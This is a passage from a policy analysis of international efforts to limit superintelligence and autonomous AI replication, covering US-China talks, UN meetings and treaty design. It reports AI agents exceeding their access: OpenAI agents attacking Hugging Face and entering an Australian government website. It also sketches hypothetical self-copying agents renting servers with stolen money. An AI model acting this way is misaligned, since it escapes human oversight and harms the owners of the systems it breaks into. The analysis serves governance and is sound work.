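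It is less clear whether China would accept limits on its own developers. The Indian Express reported that the government already regulates algorithms and training data and requires companies to label AI-generated content. It can therefore control its companies, probably more directly than the American government can. But labelling rules govern what companies do with AI and leave them free to train more capable models.

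"Human control" is also open to interpretation. It would rule out autonomous replication almost by definition, since a system that copies itself without permission has escaped control in at least one respect. But a company could claim to respect the standard while building superintelligence, as long as it believed people would stay in charge. Neither Fu's reported remarks nor Xi's identify any system that Chinese companies must not build. If China agreed to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, that would be much better evidence than another call for human control.

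### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France convened the Council's meeting on AI and international security on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech. The Council had first discussed the risks of AI in 2023, when China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse", and met on the subject again in 2024. In September it heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Delangue and Bengio.

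Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told members that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. He said the Council and similar bodies should share best practices to build each country's own capacity and should not be "establishing a global regulatory scheme". Fu called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and asked governments to give equal weight to development and security. France's foreign minister wanted an international framework to regulate AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

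The two American chief executives asked for more than their own government would support. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what models can do. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.

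Altman's test resembles the conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, but a company could apply his test to itself, while the statement leaves the judgment to scientists and the public. Amodei's preference for narrow agreements suits a replication limit better than a superintelligence ban. Neither man is reported to have proposed either measure. Leading companies also have a commercial reason to like standards that later rivals would find expensive to meet, so governments should treat their support with some caution. Even so, that support weakens the idea that the American position is fixed. If the companies asked Washington for mutual inspections with China, an administration that worries about harming them would have less reason to refuse.

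### What each country would give up

Trump's remark about winning helps explain why China might find a superintelligence ban easier to accept than the United States would. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at −100, and a ban that both sides obey at 0. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, its expected value from racing is 60 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). At a 50% chance, the expected value is 0, the same as from the ban.

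Now suppose that whoever builds superintelligence may lose control of it, at a cost to everyone of 1,000. If *r* is the probability of that happening, the government with an 80% chance of winning expects

60 × (1 − *r*) − 1,000 × *r*

The favourite would prefer the ban only if it thought the risk *r* was higher than about 6%, while the government with an even chance would prefer it at any risk above zero. The values are invented, and real governments do not decide this way, but the example shows how two rivals can agree about the danger and still disagree about a ban, because the favourite gives up more.

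China may not see itself as the weaker side. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, argued that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If both governments are optimistic about winning, both will need to see a higher risk before they prefer to stop, so evidence about loss of control could matter more than another UN vote. The example also assumes that neither side can cheat, but preventing cheating is most of the practical difficulty.

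### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have been talking about AI outside the UN. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi agreed to launch an official dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said at the time that the two sides would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

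Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the formal announcement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council describing it in almost the same words. The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. The talks are about AI in general, but the Americans called them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept its own.

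Before that summit, Bessent said the two sides were discussing uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. But the White House did not specify which incidents would count, which agencies would run the channel or how it would work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

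Under Chan's threshold, a system that had copied itself to a hundred foreign servers and done nothing else might not count. Yet that would be the best time to warn the other government, because there would still be few copies to find. Triolo's threshold would cover the system if it had broken into the servers, but perhaps not if it had rented them with stolen money.

The channel would also depend on what each government knows. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even those rules would not have produced an early warning in July, when OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

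Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Six days later his government announced its new chip restrictions, and China threatened countermeasures.

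Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. The agreement he described is broader than the principle on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi accepted in 2024. But by 28 November neither government had explained how the new agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

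The dialogue's published agenda includes neither a superintelligence ban nor a limit on AI replication, but some subjects the two governments have raised could help with one or the other.

| Subject of the talks | Use for a superintelligence ban | Use for a replication limit |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting incidents | Little, because a warning after the system exists may come too late | Could alert the other government to unauthorised copies, if the threshold is low enough |
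| Best practices for testing models before release | Could help the two sides agree on what to measure | Could include shared tests of replication |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Could make it harder to steal the weights of a very capable model | Would reduce the number of people able to release such a model, but not affect open weights |
| Human involvement in military decisions | None, because it restricts a use and leaves capability alone | Little, unless it covers the release of self-copying software |

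McGuire thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two governments would allow. If he is right, replication is the better subject to raise next, because they are already discussing agents that escape control. They could agree to treat any unauthorised copying across a border as an incident without settling which of them should lead in AI.

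### Whether the two must agree alone

No universal body can bind the United States or China without its consent, and neither government shows any sign of wanting to change that. In Shenzhen, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia jointly declared that state consent is of "paramount importance", according to Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026). They were objecting to the International Criminal Court and did not mention AI, but the same view would apply to an inspectorate for data centres.

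However, no forum can bind a state without its consent. Xi cannot bind the United States at a summit, and neither can the UN General Assembly. This means both countries must agree to a superintelligence ban, but it doesn't mean they must negotiate it alone. Their promise would have the same legal force whether they made it at a UN conference, in a smaller group or in a private room.

This reply is logically sound, but the venue affects consent more than the reply implies. Within two days in November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and said that the United States could set safeguards with China. He might well respond differently to the same text depending on whether it came from Beijing or the General Assembly. While this administration is in office, a limit that needs American consent probably has a better chance if it starts with talks between the two governments. A later president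 might see the UN differently, as the American government did in 2024.

An agreement between only the United States and China would also leave gaps. Inspectors counting new chips have to begin at the factories, and many of the most important ones are in Taiwan and South Korea. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, so inspections confined to Chinese and American territory would miss some training runs. The governments of those countries would have to let inspectors in or carry out the checks themselves.

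These governments have less power over the United States than their place in the supply chain suggests. ASML's machines contain American technology, which helps Washington restrict their sale, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support. The supplier states are therefore unlikely to cut off American developers to force Washington into a treaty. Global Times reported that Trump has also said he will not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, which would reduce the number of American sites that other governments could inspect or close. The supplier states can do much more to enforce a ban that Washington already supports.

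Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is an especially awkward case for a universal body. It is not a UN member, and China claims it as its territory, so the Assembly could create a worldwide chip-tracking system in which Taiwan had no seat. A smaller agreement could include TSMC through a contract or technical arrangement that did not address Taiwan's status. A UN treaty could allow something similar, but China would probably contest the wording.

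The two powers could also begin alone and admit others later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A superintelligence treaty would have to set the same limit on training for every country, because other governments would have good reason to refuse a treaty that exempted its founders.

Other countries have less reason to wait on autonomous replication. Australia's prime minister said in September that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and obtained files that were not public. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not oblige either government to warn Australia about another such incident. Other countries could set up their own warning network now and connect it to that channel later. The connection would require the United States and China to share information about incidents, but not to admit inspectors.

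## What universal membership adds and what it costs

A warning network for runaway AI systems covers only the countries that join it. Advocates of a universal agreement want every state to join because people can move a banned activity to a country outside the agreement, because everyone bears the risk and so has a claim to be heard, and because governments accept limits more readily when they also gain access to the benefits. If these premises hold, an agreement on superintelligence or autonomous replication should eventually include every state. But it would not follow that all 193 UN members must write it together, since a small group could draft a treaty and open it to the rest.

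### Moving to a country that has not joined

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and every state but one has joined. A developer in a member state opens a subsidiary in the remaining country and rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips there. At full speed, these chips would reach the treaty's limit in about 12 days and ten times that in about four months.

The members could prosecute the company's directors at home, refuse to buy its products and stop selling chips to the host country. But they would have no right to know what was happening inside the data centre. The host government would earn taxes from it and would break no promise by letting it operate.

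If the host had joined, its authorities would have had to register the chips on arrival, admit inspectors and stop the run. Refusing would breach the treaty, and the other members could impose whatever penalties it provided. The host might still lie, or have no staff who could tell a legal training run from an illegal one. Membership therefore helps most when the treaty also funds training for inspectors.

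The same country could shelter a self-copying system unintentionally. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and its copies use stolen money to rent servers from a hosting firm there. Investigators abroad trace the copies and ask the firm to shut them down. If it refuses, they have to send a request through diplomats to police who may have no applicable law to enforce. If the number of copies doubled every day, a ten-day delay would multiply them about a thousandfold.

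If the country had joined, its police would already have the power to shut the copies down. The investigators could call a 24-hour contact point of the kind the UN Cybercrime Convention requires of its parties. The police could also order the firm to keep its records, which might show where other copies had gone.

According to the UN, Guterres told the Dialogue in July 2026 that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. That is too optimistic about countries that sign a treaty they cannot afford to enforce, but the examples support his general point.

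A superintelligence ban can work even if a country with few advanced chips stays out, as long as members sell chips only to each other. The parties to the Montreal Protocol similarly banned trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Trade restrictions would do much less to stop a self-copying AI system, because almost every country already has servers to rent.

### Who has a claim to be heard

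"Because this affects us all, global coordination is indispensable," Guterres told the Assembly in September, according to ITWeb. President Lula of Brazil complained at the same meeting that a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Panel (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Someone in Lima would be as exposed to a loss of control over superintelligence as someone in San Francisco, but has no say over the government that regulates the company building it.

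This is a strong argument for consulting every country, but a weaker one for deciding by majority in the Assembly, where Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Defenders of equal votes can answer that any other formula would be harder to agree on, and that weighting votes by computing power would give the most influence to the countries creating the danger. But they still have to explain why a majority of governments should settle the question when most of the world's people might disagree with that majority.

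### Access in return for limits

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that benefits bring countries into a treaty. China and India stayed out at first because they expected to make far more refrigerators and did not want to pay for expensive substitutes. The treaty already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its parties created a fund to cover those countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member eventually followed. The treaty's trade restrictions also pushed countries to join, so the effect of the fund alone can't be determined.

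Developing countries have a similar complaint about AI. According to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026), Guterres said in July that private investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into the technology while many developing countries received "just a trickle". He also said that a third of humanity was still offline. A treaty could offer these countries computing power, trained staff and access to tested models.

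Help with enforcing a replication limit would also protect a country against ordinary computer crime, but countries would be harder to compensate for accepting a superintelligence ban. The Montreal fund paid for substitutes that did the same job, so people who gave up the old chemicals still had refrigerators. Supporters of a ban would say that weaker AI is the substitute, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that controllable tools can drive scientific discovery and cure diseases. But Guterres has raised hopes that AI could "compress decades of development into years", according to the United Nations. A government that expected such gains from superintelligence in particular would want to know what it would get in exchange for giving them up.

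### What a universal negotiation costs

Offering benefits also changes what governments spend their time discussing. In Shanghai in July, Guterres named safety, environmental sustainability and capacity in developing countries as three priorities for AI governance. In the Assembly's September debate, President Lee of South Korea concentrated on the danger that only some countries would gain from AI. A treaty that ignored these reasonable concerns would probably lose the votes of many developing countries, but a committee will take longer to finish a prohibition if it has to settle financing and technology transfer first.

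Pursuing access can even make the ban harder to enforce. President Macron of France told the Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models, and that France intended to compete at the frontier. He also wanted each region to be able to audit the models it uses. If governments followed his advice, more people could check AI systems, but inspectors would have many more places to watch.

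Negotiators may also weaken a text so that more countries can accept it. The UN Cybercrime Convention, for example, lets each party require dishonest or criminal intent for the crime of illegal access to computers. A similar option in a replication treaty would let parties excuse developers who carelessly allowed a system to spread, even though carelessness is the most likely cause of such spread.

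Relying on the UN would also mean relying on its budget. On 30 April 2026, member states owed the UN $6.34 billion for its regular budget and peacekeeping, and the United States and China owed about 88% of that, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account*. Both made large payments in September. An AI inspectorate funded from the regular budget would get much of its money from the two countries it most needed to inspect, and either could slow its work by paying late.

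### Five years of talks

The Cybercrime Convention also shows how long a universal negotiation can take. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to create a committee to draft it. The pandemic delayed substantive talks until February 2022. Negotiators agreed on the text in August 2024, and the Assembly adopted it that December, five years after the vote to create the committee. It then needed 40 ratifications to take effect.

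AI could change a great deal in that time. Researchers often measure progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In 2026 both Anthropic and UK AISI put the doubling time of this measure at about four months. Five years contain 15 such periods, so task length would grow by a factor of

2¹⁵ = 32,768

If AI systems could manage one-hour tasks when the Assembly approved the talks, they could manage tasks equal to about 16 years of full-time work by the time it adopted the treaty. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last and most of the measured tasks involve software. If task length doubled every seven months instead, it would still grow almost 400-fold over the same period.

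Long talks would also weaken a compute ceiling. If delegates set a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations at their first meeting, and better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given system by two-thirds each year, then by the end of the talks the ceiling would allow a system that had originally needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that the numbers should go in an annex rather than the main text. An AI treaty could be much shorter than the Cybercrime Convention, which has 68 articles. A few articles could set out the duties, and the annex could contain the compute ceiling and the replication tests. The parties would agree in advance on a quicker way to revise the annex.

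Nearly every state already accepts such a procedure for drugs. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, the World Health Organization can recommend controls on a new substance. A commission of 53 states then votes, and a decision to control the substance binds each party as soon as it receives notice, without parliamentary ratification. The commission normally votes once a year, which would roughly suit a compute ceiling but would be slow after a sudden advance in AI.

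A short treaty would still leave the hardest argument unresolved. Governments accept quick decisions about drugs partly because few of them want to sell those drugs. Lowering a compute ceiling could block an American or Chinese company's next model, so both governments would probably demand a veto over revisions, as the MIRI draft gives them. Delegates might then spend as long negotiating the voting rule as they would have spent on the ceiling itself. Even so, setting the ceiling in an annex that can be revised would be better than fixing it permanently in the treaty.

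### Proposals that give the UN part of the work

None of the main proposals of September 2026 would have the Assembly negotiate a complete ban. In his farewell address on 22 September, Guterres asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" and to work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with "credible and independent oversight" (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). He also asked the countries leading in AI to share information about new risks and cooperate on testing.

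"Pacing" could mean anything from slower releases to a halt. Guterres did not propose a ceiling, name the overseer, or explain what would happen if the overseer found a dangerous project. According to ITWeb, he singled out two points on which the world should already agree: children must not be test subjects for unregulated AI, and machines must not make life-and-death decisions. He did not include superintelligence or autonomous replication.

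He had told reporters the week before that national action was essential, but that isolated voluntary measures applied unevenly across countries would not be enough, according to The Tribune's *Can't afford to ignore their concerns*. This was his case for a common framework, but it also counts against his own framework if that turns out to be voluntary.

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched the day before his speech, is more specific. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders. They represented 20 states, because two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, though news reports widely described the call as a declaration by 22 countries. The states included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States,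 China, Britain or France (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory tests before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. Their proposed institution would set standards and "enable" verification, which could mean sending inspectors or approving other people's methods. They did not specify who would run it, which states would vote in it or what the capability thresholds would be.

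The institution would also call states together when an AI system crossed a threshold. A meeting called at superintelligence itself would come too late, but a much lower threshold, such as a system that can do most AI research without help, might leave states time to act. For replication, the trigger could be an unreleased model that passes every test of the separate skills involved. In either case, states would have promised only to meet.

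The Call also does not ask anyone to slow down, although one of its sponsors, Prime Minister Støre of Norway, said that development of the most advanced models must go at a speed that keeps them under control, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Leaving pace out probably made it easier for 20 governments to sign, and the pressure to make such omissions would be far greater among 193.

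The Future of Life Institute welcomed such appeals but thought them insufficient. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) wanted every country to require licences for AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the Call itself a few days later and again urged limits on recursive self-improvement.

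Aguirre's plan is universal in a different sense, because every country would enforce it without having to wait for a treaty. Exclusion from markets would also partly address relocation, since a company that moved its training abroad would still lose its customers in every country that applied the rule. It would constrain a military project much less, because such a project has no customers, and it would not constrain a self-copying system at all. A small country acting alone would also have little influence on a large company.

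Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, also preferred national and European law. He objected that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thinks the EU and the American government could already act against the leading companies by enforcing European legislation and existing laws on computer attacks. This would be faster, but those laws punish harm and bad conduct, and no one has shown that they would forbid a company from building superintelligence carefully.

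| Proposal | Who would decide | Who would verify | Who has signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's framework | States, in a forum he did not specify | An independent overseer he did not name | Nobody, since it was a speech |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | UN members would decide whether to create an institution, which would set standards | Independent evaluators, with help from the institution | 20 states and the European Commission at its launch; 32 states and the Commission by 20 November |
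| Future of Life Institute | Each government | Presumably national licensing authorities | No state |

### Where to start

Sponsors of a limit could start talks in the Assembly, between the United States and China, or among a coalition of willing states. Starting in the Assembly would include every country from the first day. The earliest realistic date for a negotiating mandate is probably late 2027, after the second Dialogue and during the session that reviews the Global Digital Compact. If talks then moved at the pace of the Cybercrime Convention, the Assembly would adopt a treaty in late 2032, and ratification would follow.

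The history of that convention gives more reason to expect eventual agreement than quick agreement. Russia sponsored the 2019 mandate, and the vote was almost as close as the one on its AI draft in November 2026. The United States voted against the mandate but joined the consensus when the Assembly adopted the finished treaty, so a negotiation that starts divided can still end in agreement. But American law already prohibited most of what the convention covers, so the United States gave up little by joining. The same might be true of a replication treaty but would not be true of a superintelligence treaty.

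Talks between the United States and China could halt large training runs sooner than any other route, if both wanted a halt. But if either government walked out over chips or Taiwan, other countries would have no treaty text and no trained inspectors. If the talks succeeded, the two governments would still have to persuade other countries to accept a limit those countries had not helped to write, probably by offering them access to computing power or models.

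A coalition can begin without either of them, and this one is already growing. On 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text in Paris promising to report known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*. Their evaluations are supposed to cover loss of control. The promise is weak, since the French presidency's announcement mentioned no timetable or penalties, but the signatories include two of the American companies that a superintelligence ban would have to stop.

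The coalition's leaders have not committed to working through the UN. President Stubb of Finland would like a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it is part of the UN. Støre looks to the G7 and the G20, two smaller groups of large economies, which he considers more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*. Britain plans to make AI a leading topic at the G20 when it takes over the presidency in 2027. British and Norwegian ministers also agreed in November to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so other members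 would have to persuade them because they could not outvote them.

Cybercrime offers a precedent for the coalition route too. The Council of Europe, with the United States, Japan and others, drafted the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime from 1997 to 2001. That was hardly less time than the UN later needed for its own treaty. But the Budapest Convention took effect in 2004 and had more than 70 parties by the time the Assembly adopted the UN treaty, which borrowed many of the same offences. A coalition does not necessarily negotiate much faster, but its members can apply their rules while other states are still negotiating.

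The most promising way to limit autonomous replication is for the coalition's members to agree on tests, legal powers and contact points first, then take a working system to the Assembly and offer other countries help to join it. The coalition could do less about superintelligence because it could not stop American training runs. But inspections practised at its members' own data centres would give the United States and China a tested method to adopt if they ever agreed to stop developing superintelligence.

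### A new Secretary-General

When Guterres leaves office at the end of December, his framework will lose its main advocate. The Security Council had not agreed on a successor after its tenth informal vote on 30 November, according to UA.NEWS's *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres*. At least one permanent member opposed each of the three leading candidates, and the American ambassador suggested that the UN might need an acting leader in January.

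A Secretary-General can commission reports, bring governments together and keep a subject on the agenda, but cannot create a framework without states. The next Secretary-General will have avoided an American veto, and so may be reluctant to begin by promoting AI oversight that President Trump has rejected. An acting leader would have even less authority to do so. According to The Korea Times' *What will the next leader of the UN need* (2026), the UN is also trying to eliminate hundreds of mandates to save money. This makes it a bad time to ask for a new one. The coalition depends much less on who holds the post, because its members can sign agreements and share test results without the UN.
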